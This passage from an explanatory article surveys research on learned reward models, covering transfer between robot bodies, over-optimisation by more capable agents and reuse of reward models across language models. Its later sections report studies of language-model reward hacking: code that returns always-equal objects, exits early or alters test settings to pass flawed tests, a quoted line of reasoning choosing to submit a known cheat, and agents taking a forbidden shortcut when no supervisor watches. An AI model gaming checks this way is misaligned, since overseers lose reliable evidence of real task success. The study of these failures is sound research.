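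The comparisons let Robometer learn from failures that nobody has scored. It's hard to put a number on a robot's progress when it drops a cup halfway to the sink, but the attempt is clearly worse than a successful one. Other comparisons pair a normal video with a rewound one, or the right task with the wrong one. Robometer gets eight frames from each video, so it can't use a recording's length to judge its quality.

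For testing, the researchers collected new recordings at three universities. Three of the robots in these recordings did not appear in the training data: a pair of small Koch arms, a two-armed Trossen robot and a small arm called the SO-101. The models had to rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ordering scores about 0.

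| Robot | In Robometer's training data? | RoboReward 4B | Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | Robometer, trained on a million recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, first laboratory | Yes | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Franka, second laboratory | Yes | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| xArm | Yes | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Two Koch arms | No | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Trossen | No | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| SO-101 | No | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

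The full Robometer averages 0.65 on the familiar robots and 0.64 on the unfamiliar ones. This is encouraging evidence that its scores carry over to new bodies, though the test is small. The paper lists 150 recordings of the Koch arms, 30 of the SO-101 and 27 of the Trossen. The tasks also differed between robots, so easier tasks could hide a loss of accuracy on a new body.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between Robometer's scores and elapsed time in successful videos from the new scenes. This is much weaker evidence, because any score that rises steadily with time would correlate highly, even if it had nothing to do with the task.

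### Training robots on the score

Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward on a real WidowX arm, which learned by trial and error from a score at the end of each attempt. They compared RoboReward with human judgements and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and ran each trained policy 20 times.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
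| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgements | 75% | 90% |

Gemini made some obvious mistakes, such as giving 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on a Franka arm. On a one-stage task, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, the final success rate was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

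These are good results, but the WidowX and the Franka both appear in the reward models' training data. The evidence for unfamiliar robots is weaker. For the SO-101, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to score a fixed set of expert and clumsy recordings, then trained policies for two tasks from the scored data. Success rates averaged 2.4 times those of the best alternative. Since the robot didn't explore during training, it couldn't discover behaviour that Robometer would score wrongly.

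For the Trossen robot, Robometer selected the 100 most relevant clips from a collection of unlabelled recordings, and an existing policy was then trained to imitate them. On two tasks, the policy's success rate averaged 4.5 times that of the best alternative. This shows that Robometer is useful for choosing data on a new body. Because the policy was not trained to maximise Robometer's score, the result does not show that the score is a safe reward.

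The Robometer study tested scoring on about 200 recordings of three unfamiliar robots, but it tested training with the score as a reward on only two tasks with one unfamiliar robot. In XIRL's small simulated tests, a fourth body practised with a reward learned from three others, which is in some ways a more direct test of transfer.

Wu and colleagues trained separate models to predict progress, judge completion and compare two moments. They tested the progress model on four tasks with two real robots, but they don't say that either robot was new to the model. They collected 60 attempts per task, used the model's scores to decide which attempts to copy, and retrained the policy. Success rates rose on all four tasks, by 12 to 80 percentage points. The same vision-language model was less reliable without the extra training. It raised success at pulling a tissue from a box from 8% to 95%, but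 lowered success at opening a drawer from 47% to 18%.

Wu and colleagues also compared reward models on simulated tasks that were not in the training data, starting from a policy that succeeded 55.6% of the time. Training with their progress score raised this to 58.9% and training with Robometer to 57.4%, while training with the larger RoboReward model lowered it to 53.4%. Even training with the simulator's own reward raised it to only 60.7%. They trained one policy for each reward and evaluated it five times, and the results typically varied by one or two points, so the ranking of the reward models is uncertain.

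RoboReward's poor result here is surprising, because Lee and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on recordings and success in training. However, they compared versions of one model on three simulated tasks that it had been trained to score. The correlation may be weaker across models of different designs, as Mattson and colleagues found with rewards learned from videos.

### Stalls, mistakes and recoveries

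A reward model also has to respond properly when a learning robot stops making progress or undoes its progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of five kinds of real robot. It includes attempts in which the robot moves but achieves nothing, violates part of the instruction or undoes something it had already done. In other videos, the camera misses the decisive moment.

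In a test of 27 reward models, the best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them or filter data. But scores given during an attempt matched how attempts normally unfold more closely than the actual state of the task. When elapsed time and real progress diverged, scores from most of the progress models tested followed elapsed time. None of the 27 models signalled when the view needed to judge the attempt was missing.

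RoboReward was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. This fits its training, since it was trained to judge only how an attempt ended. The 3-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested caught fewer than half of the cases of lost progress, although it should be better suited to this task because it compares two moments and predicts whether the robot has moved closer to its goal or further away.

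Their survey also describes two other benchmarks for this problem. Suboptimal-Value-Bench has 800 recordings with hesitations and retries. RoboValue has 2,792 test recordings in which deliberate failures lead to different outcomes, depending on how the robot recovers. Both focus on errors and recovery, so a good score on either wouldn't show that a model works on a new body.

Several newer systems in the survey try to avoid the weaknesses of time labels. World Value Models repeats or reverses frames during training, so its labels can stay flat or fall. ProcVLM lists the remaining actions and estimates progress from that list. This could suit robots with different strategies, because a gripper that carries pens one by one has a longer list than a hand that scoops them up. But if the list is wrong, the score will rise smoothly as the robot follows the wrong procedure. RynnValue instead predicts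 the number of seconds left, so a slow robot and a fast one get different values in the same situation.

### Would more varied data close the gap?

The two surveys are cautious about transfer between bodies. Zhang, Wu and colleagues find it attractive because videos of people are far more abundant than robot demonstrations, but challenging because bodies differ in how they move and touch things, which actions they can take, how they appear on camera and how they carry out a task. Liang, Lin and colleagues want researchers to show transfer by testing the reward model itself, and to state any adjustment they made for the new setting. They also warn that scale doesn't remove assumptions built into the labels.

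Some good evidence supports adding more varied data. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer only to predict progress, it ranked attempts in the new scenes with an average τ of 0.29. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.51, and adding recorded failures raised it to 0.64.

Lee and colleagues found that failures from one robot aren't enough. They trained the smaller RoboReward model without changed instructions or shortened videos, so its only examples of failure came from the Franka trials. Its error on the Franka trials hardly changed, but its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of changing instructions and shortening videos, because the researchers used the same methods to create most of the failures in the benchmark.

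The effect of more training data is less clear. The last two columns of the rankings table compare Robometer trained on RoboReward's 45,000 examples with the same model trained on a million recordings. The larger collection raised the average from 0.49 to 0.65 on familiar robots, but only from 0.62 to 0.64 on unfamiliar ones. Among the unfamiliar robots, it improved the result on the SO-101 and worsened it on the other two. Most of the measured gain came on robots that the training data already covered, but there were too few test recordings to rule out that extra data helps with new bodies.

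The choice of training data also seems to matter. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tried two collections of human videos. Training on Epic-Kitchens, which shows people cooking in cluttered kitchens, helped the model score robots, but training on EgoDex, which shows people handling objects, did not. They suggest that the varied backgrounds in Epic-Kitchens may explain the difference. General knowledge from pre-training also appears essential. When they trained a smaller network on the same million recordings without starting from a vision-language model, its rankings in the new scenes were no better than chance (τ = 0.01).

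Training on data from more bodies can't fix the time labels, which, like HOLD's estimated times, reflect both a demonstrator's abilities and its goal. With videos of more arms grasping plugs, a model could estimate their average pace more accurately, but a new arm may still have a very different pace. Recordings of many bodies failing, stalling and recovering would be more useful, but the large robot datasets still consist mostly of successful demonstrations.

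## What happens when a more capable agent optimises the same reward

When a robot keeps its body but gets a better planner, the dynamics and the reward model stay the same, and only the quality of its search changes. A weak agent may be safe only because it never finds the behaviour that the reward model scores wrongly, like a clumsy table robot that never discovers stacking.

### One bad answer in a thousand

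In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers to a question and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is useless but scores higher than all the others. The reward model picks such an answer whenever the $n$ samples include one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^n$.

To see the effect on quality, let the useless answers be worth 0. Let the true quality of the others vary evenly between 0 and 1, and let the reward model score them correctly. The best of $n$ ordinary answers is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average, so the average true quality of the chosen answer is

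$$0.999^n \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Samples | Chance of picking a useless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.01 |

True quality peaks at about 31 samples and then falls, although the highest reward-model score keeps rising. The same reward model is very useful to an agent that can draw ten samples, but an agent that draws 1,000 would do better without it.

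An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the problem. On random pairs of answers, the reward model picks the worse one only about 0.2% of the time, so a test with 100 pairs has an 82% chance of showing no mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the general point that accuracy on the training data doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the optimised policy's outputs, because optimisation changes which outputs are common.

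Not every error causes a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. All its numbers are wrong, but best-of-n sampling makes the same choices as with the true reward. Random noise is worse but still fairly harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. The share of any gain in the score that is real is then

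$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If true quality and the reward model's random errors vary equally, half of each gain in score is real, however hard the agent optimises. True quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. This can happen if longer answers were always better in the training data, because the reward model may then give longer answers higher scores even when they are far too long.

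Errors in a learned reward therefore don't settle how an agent will behave. Joar Skalse and others proposed in 2022 to call a proxy hackable if it ever ranks a worse policy above a better one, as measured by the true reward. The steady table robot's learned reward is hackable because it ranks sweeping above doing nothing, but the policy it ranks highest is still the right one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable doesn't tell us whether the resulting policy will be good, bad or catastrophic.

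Taking more samples is only one way to be more capable. A better writer might produce the useless answer less often. If it did so once in 100,000 answers, best-of-1,000 sampling would pick a useless answer only about 1% of the time. But some of the reward model's mistakes take skill to exploit, and a weak agent wouldn't find them however many samples it took. Greater capability can therefore make over-optimisation either more or less likely.

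### Cars that stop to speed up traffic

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first systematic experiments on this question. The experiments used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Agents were trained on nine proxy rewards, each wrong in a plausible way. Some gave the wrong weight to one goal, some replaced a goal with a similar one, and one measured the goal in only part of the road network.

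They then trained agents on the proxies and measured the true reward as the agents became more capable in four ways.

| What improved | Task | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy network | All four | Generally rose | Fell with five of the nine proxies |
| Number of training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Precision of the car's acceleration | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
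| Amount of testing for infection | COVID | No clear change | Fell slightly |

Finer actions and better observations are arguably changes to an agent's body, so only network size and training time change its capability alone. Even these two can have different effects. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training did harm but larger networks did not.

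With four of the proxies, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a highway. The true reward penalises long commutes, while the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the self-driving car on the ramp so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car's passengers never reached their destination. Testing only the small networks would not have revealed this problem with the proxy.

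Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases they checked, even among the trained agents' own attempts, so the proxies weren't obviously bad. Harm was absent only when the correlation was very high. The team also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted network, but every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

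More capability was sometimes harmless or helpful. In one Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, though some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start, where it could survive without shooting. The insulin result is also weaker evidence of harm than it sounds. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. They did worse because the true reward in that task was cost, but many patients would choose the lower health risk.

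These results come from small networks with handwritten rewards. A learned reward model may have many more errors, in places nobody has anticipated, and a language model starts with far more knowledge than a network trained from scratch.

### Do larger language models over-optimise sooner?

Gao and colleagues tested this with language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the score from one of the smaller models and used the gold model to measure the result.

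To measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point, they used the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for ten samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

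Both curves rise and then fall. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early gains, and $\beta$ reflects the later losses. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000 samples.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The researchers expected the larger policy to over-optimise faster, but both reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from training, but only because it started out better. The result held with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, which is that training on a reward works like updating a prior belief, and a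 larger policy is a more accurate prior.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* briefly tests only two policy sizes and calls the result "very preliminary evidence". It also warns that its policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves might not hold for stronger policies.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a clearer effect of size, but only with one kind of reward model. Its reward models, called judges, are language models that read two short stories and name the better one. "Answer-Only" judges give just the verdict, while "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning first. During training, a policy writes two stories for each prompt, the judge picks one, and online DPO makes the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one. A larger judge, trained to predict votes on Reddit stories,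 is the gold evaluator and gives the policy an Elo rating at each stage of training.

With a Thinking judge of 4 billion parameters, larger policies peaked earlier. The last column shows how much higher a policy's peak rating was with an Answer-Only judge of the same size.

| Policy size (parameters) | Peak with a Thinking judge | Advantage of the Answer-Only judge, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end, at about step 460 | −35 |
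| 1.7 billion | Near the end | 113 |
| 4 billion | About step 320 | 135 |
| 8 billion | About step 130 | 302 |

A 302-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons, so the choice of judge made a large difference for the largest policy and little for the smallest. With Answer-Only judges, larger policies reached higher ratings, and the largest was still near its best at step 450. Even with the Thinking judge, the largest policy had the highest peak rating of the four, so stopping its training early could have kept the benefit of its extra capability.

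The Thinking judges had been more accurate on a fixed test of human-written stories, but they trained worse policies in seven of the eight settings where Raychev and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge. This fits the example of the bad answer in a thousand, where average accuracy is a poor guide to the mistakes that optimisation will find.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy and Raychev and colleagues report training steps, but comparing both results in training steps makes the disagreement larger. Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved away from its start more slowly at each step, so if it peaked at the same distance as the smaller one, it must have peaked later in training.

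Other differences are harder to rule out:

- Gao and colleagues used reward models that output a number, and optimised them with best-of-n sampling and an older reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. Raychev and colleagues used judges that compare two stories, and online DPO.
- Gao and colleagues tested general instructions, and Raychev and colleagues tested creative writing.
- Raychev and colleagues' policies and judges come from the same model family, which may itself affect how well a reward works.

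The most informative comparison comes from Raychev and colleagues' experiment, where changing the judge while keeping the same policies and algorithm removed the early peak. This suggests that the reward model's particular errors matter more than the policy's size alone. It doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently.

Both experiments use a learned model in place of people. This is a particular concern with the stories, because the gold evaluator is an Answer-Only judge from the same family and may miss the same flaws as other such judges. In one run, 94% of the stories at the peak of Answer-Only training had the same opening line, which human readers would surely mind. When Raychev and colleagues asked another AI judge to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the Answer-Only story in 42 of 80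 cases, which is no clear preference. They ran each setting only once.

A later experiment with more policy sizes supports Gao and colleagues. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak AI model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and three stronger models later reviewed its decisions. Early in training, all three reviewers rejected about 39% of the criteria that the weak checker had newly marked as met. This share rose by about 25 percentage points for every policy size. The reviewers still rated the larger policies' answers as better, so greater capability neither caused nor prevented exploitation of the weak checker.

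### Exploits that take skill

A policy of any size can exploit some flaws in a weak checker by accident. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, the checker often gave credit for answers that met only part of a criterion or were merely on the right topic. Other flaws take specific knowledge to exploit, which a larger model is more likely to have.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to solve programming problems with deliberately flawed tests. A program could cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by exiting before the tests finished, or by changing the test settings. For their main model, which had 14 billion parameters, the share of solutions that passed a complete set of tests rose to 49% around step 100, then fell to 12% as cheating rose to about 65%. Beigi and colleagues also observed that larger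 models began to reason explicitly about the flawed tests and how to satisfy them.

Gao and colleagues warned about a similar case. A small model might seem safe only because it rarely finds flaws in the reward. Engineers who tested a reward on that model alone would then learn little about what a larger one would do.

### Larger models with the same exploits

In other tasks the exploit is so easy that every model finds it. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of small grid games from 2017 into text for *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. Each game gives the agent a visible reward and has a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. They trained language models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the visible reward.

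In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. This earned the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters about 22 points of visible reward, but a hidden score near 0. Completing laps gives a hidden score of nearly 50.

In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a forbidden tile, and the game punishes the agent for taking that path only when a supervisor is present. Here the hidden score did improve with model size. It stayed near 0 for the small models, reached about 10 in two of three runs with 7 billion parameters, and reached about 25 with 14 billion. But the visible reward also rose, from about 25 at 7 billion parameters to about 40 at 14 billion. Çağatan and Zhao say the gap narrowed at 14 billion, but by these rounded figures it was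 about 15 points at both sizes. For cost reasons, they also stopped the largest model's runs on these two games before training had settled.

They attribute the failures to poor exploration. A language model can read the map well enough to head straight for the nearest reward, so it settles on the exploit before trying anything else. Encouraging exploration in the prompt only delayed this. Giving the model a longer memory of its moves or more detailed feedback on each step didn't help.

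Exploration can't be the whole explanation for Boat Race, though. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the game earned a visible reward of 24, only slightly more than the 22 for going back and forth. With so small a difference, a better optimiser might well stay with the exploit. This failure is more like the ambiguity between rewards that fit the same behaviour than like over-optimisation, because the reward barely distinguishes the intended policy from a useless one.

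### Rewards that are accurate enough

More capability is useful when the reward model is accurate on the outputs that the stronger agent will produce. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical training with a better checker, GPT-OSS-120B. The share of newly credited criteria that all the reviewers rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, whereas with the weak checker it had climbed from 39% to 65%. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the better checker kept its gains to the end.

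Larger reward models helped in the other experiments too. Gao and colleagues found that $\beta$, which controls the later losses, shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Raychev and colleagues found that a policy with 4 billion parameters kept improving when they enlarged its Answer-Only judge to 14 billion, so it can help to use a reward model larger than the policy it trains.

However, a perfect checker can't make up for a bad list of criteria. About 90% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' lists went to things an answer should contain, and very little to errors it should avoid. Even with the better checker, the trained policy's answers became more complete but also longer and less accurate. Judges who used the list preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of medical prompts, but when the same judges assessed overall quality without the list, they preferred the original policy's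 answers on 78%.

Designers can also update the reward model as the agent improves, by collecting new comparisons of its latest outputs. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that doing this at $k$ evenly spaced stages raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

### Keeping the agent near its starting point

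Another option is to limit optimisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling can make any answer at most $n$ times as likely as before. With ten samples, an answer that used to appear once in 1,000 samples appears at most 1% of the time, however high its score. This limit holds even if we don't know where the reward model's errors are.

In reinforcement learning, designers usually penalise the KL divergence from the starting policy instead. This gives a weaker guarantee, because the penalty applies to an average. Best-of-10 sampling has a KL divergence of 1.4, but another policy with the same KL divergence could give the useless answer 29% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Gao and colleagues caution that a small but well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimisation methods. In their experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping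 early.

A tight limit also gives up much of the benefit of a good reward. When Raychev and colleagues loosened the limit on drift from the starting policy by a factor of 50, the highest gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Any such limit is relative to the agent's starting behaviour, so it gives little protection if a more capable model already tends to exploit flaws before training.

### Agents that understand the task

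An agent that understands what people want may do it even when the reward doesn't require it. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking was the model that completed laps without training or being told the goal, while GPT-5 mini went back and forth over an arrow. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22. But good results can be accidental. In a game that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it mistook the off switch for an item to collect. In Absent Supervisor, the same model took the forbidden short cut, as the others did.

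Larger studies of programming also suggest that better models game tests less. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build 30 substantial programs, such as databases and an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as real users would. Nearly every model passed the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores partly measures skill, since a weak model may fail the hidden tests without having tried to cheat. More search, which also counts as more capability, didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse as agents kept revising their code.

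*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a similar decline across successive AI agents, each an improvement on the last. The agents wrote code to speed up calculations, and the share of cases in which a measured gain was an exploit fell from 55% to 39% and then 32%. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models that answer questions about images also exploited their rewards less, but the largest still did so 11.9% of the time when trained with the better of two rewards.

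Understanding the task does little to prevent an exploit if training rewards the exploit more than a real solution. By step 140, Beigi and colleagues' model wrote in its reasoning that its trick didn't solve the problem, then continued, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

Whether an agent cheats may therefore depend on how easily it can earn the reward honestly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied two small models that stopped cheating for a while during training and then resumed. With easier problems, the stronger model kept solving them honestly, while the weaker one, which still got fewer right, went back to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards training, both models returned to cheating sooner.

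## Reusing a reward model to train a different language model

The same action can move two robots with different bodies to different places. But whichever chat model adds a word to its answer, the next state is the old text with that word at the end. In theory, this makes reusing a reward model easier for language models than for robots.

### Why text is an easier case

For a chat model, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Each action appends its token to the text, so the dynamics are deterministic and the same for every model. Designers usually don't discount within an answer, and the reward model scores the finished text. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover only cases where the target agent has different dynamics or a different discount factor, so they don't apply here.

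Comparisons of whole answers also determine the reward almost completely. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons reveal the difference in reward between any two answers to a prompt, leaving only a constant for each prompt unknown. Potential shaping can change the reward of a whole answer only by such a constant.

This constant doesn't affect best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy under the penalty is then

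$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Adding a constant to every answer's reward multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. In this ideal case, a reward learned once would work for every language model.

### Where the argument breaks down

The ideal case requires comparisons that cover every answer the new model might write. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two datasets of about 80,000 and 270,000 pairs, but even a single prompt has far more possible answers than that. The scores of answers outside the dataset depend on how the network extrapolates. Two language models could in principle write the same texts, but in practice they write different ones, much as a wheeled robot and a legged robot explore different parts of a house.

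The argument also treats each answer separately, but in a conversation, an answer influences what the user writes next. Suppose a reward model happens to give two extra points to every answer to an angry message. This is harmless if designers train the language model on one answer at a time, but if they train it on the total reward for a conversation, it can get more reward by making users angry.

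The robots' problem also arises with tools, because two agents can issue the same search and get different results. If one agent's search tool always finds the right page, we can't tell from its transcripts whether the reward is for searching or for finding the page. A reward model that rewards searching would encourage an agent with a bad search tool to make useless searches, just as "0.9 for pressing *a*" misled the agent with swapped buttons.

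Even when a new language model gives only single answers without using tools, a reused reward model can misjudge unfamiliar answers, or its scores can interact badly with the way the new model learns.

### Judging a model's own answers

In *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a reward model that did well on standard tests was much worse at judging the answers of the models it was supposed to train. The researchers trained reward models and policies from Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, on questions from Stack Exchange. Their best reward model could reliably tell good reference answers from worse ones, including on the prompts they used for reinforcement learning. They then had two of their policies answer 1,000 of those prompts and asked people which answer was better. The reward model disagreed with the people on about 40% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected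 from random guessing.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the raters, since people often disagree about which of two answers is better. But when Lu and colleagues removed the prompts that caused disagreement, reinforcement learning gave significantly better results, so the reward model was at least part of the problem.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models with different reward models and had members of the public vote on the answers. Among the top reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, then the standard test for reward models, tended to produce less popular language models.

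### The effect of lineage

RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to that test. For most of its prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The answers come from 20 language models, partly because Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on.

The first experiment tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it performs in best-of-n sampling. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual recall. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

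They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu 3 lineage and were trained on uncorrupted data that included the Tulu preference data. These raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7, even though their own benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69. Three others, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 but raised the language model's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

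The rows below show reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data. Two numbers in a cell come from two separate reward models. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their numbers are comparable only within each column.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
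| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With the same data and settings, building the reward model on a different language model removed more than half of PPO's benefit. Yet the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 finished answers. Malik and colleagues also trained some Tulu-based reward models on deliberately reversed preferences. One scored only 42 on the benchmark but still raised the language model's score to 56.4, as high as the best Llama-based reward model did.

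The last row shows a smaller loss from mismatched data. The prompts for PPO came from the Tulu collection, so a reward model trained only on Skywork's data scored answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

### What the lineage result leaves open

All 17 runs trained the same language model. To show that matching matters, the researchers would also need to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both kinds of reward model. If the Tulu-based reward models did better with Llama too, the cause would be the Llama-based reward models and not the mismatch. Three mismatched reward models are also too few to show how much the loss usually varies.

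Both lineages descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and split only when different developers trained them to follow instructions. The size of the drop is therefore surprising, but the experiment didn't test reward models from unrelated families. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement.

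Differences in the scale of the scores could also explain the gap. PPO weighs the reward against a KL penalty, so if a reward model's scores are close together, the penalty keeps the policy nearer to its starting point. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The researchers still found the gap when they repeated the Llama-based runs with a penalty about a third weaker, but a large difference in scale would need a larger correction.

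Other experiments show that reward models can work across model families. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) used a reward model to train Mistral 7B Instruct, raising its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of answers to instructions, from 15.8% to 42.8%. Versions of the reward model refined on answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct improved Mistral's results by up to another 4.8 points, so what the reward model learned from Llama's answers was useful for Mistral too. The training was a single round of DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and, like best-of-n sampling, uses the order of the scores but not their size.

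*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also reports success with PPO. Its reward model, POLAR, scores an answer using a reference answer to the same prompt. Training a Llama 3.1 model with the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR improved the Llama model's average result on 20 benchmarks by 9.0%, and the result was 6.7% better than with a conventional 72-billion-parameter reward model. The reference answer may explain much of this, since it gives the reward model an example of a good answer and reduces the need to extrapolate. But the method requires a reference answer for every training prompt.

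### When a correct ranking teaches slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this using reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the answers that a particular language model tends to write:

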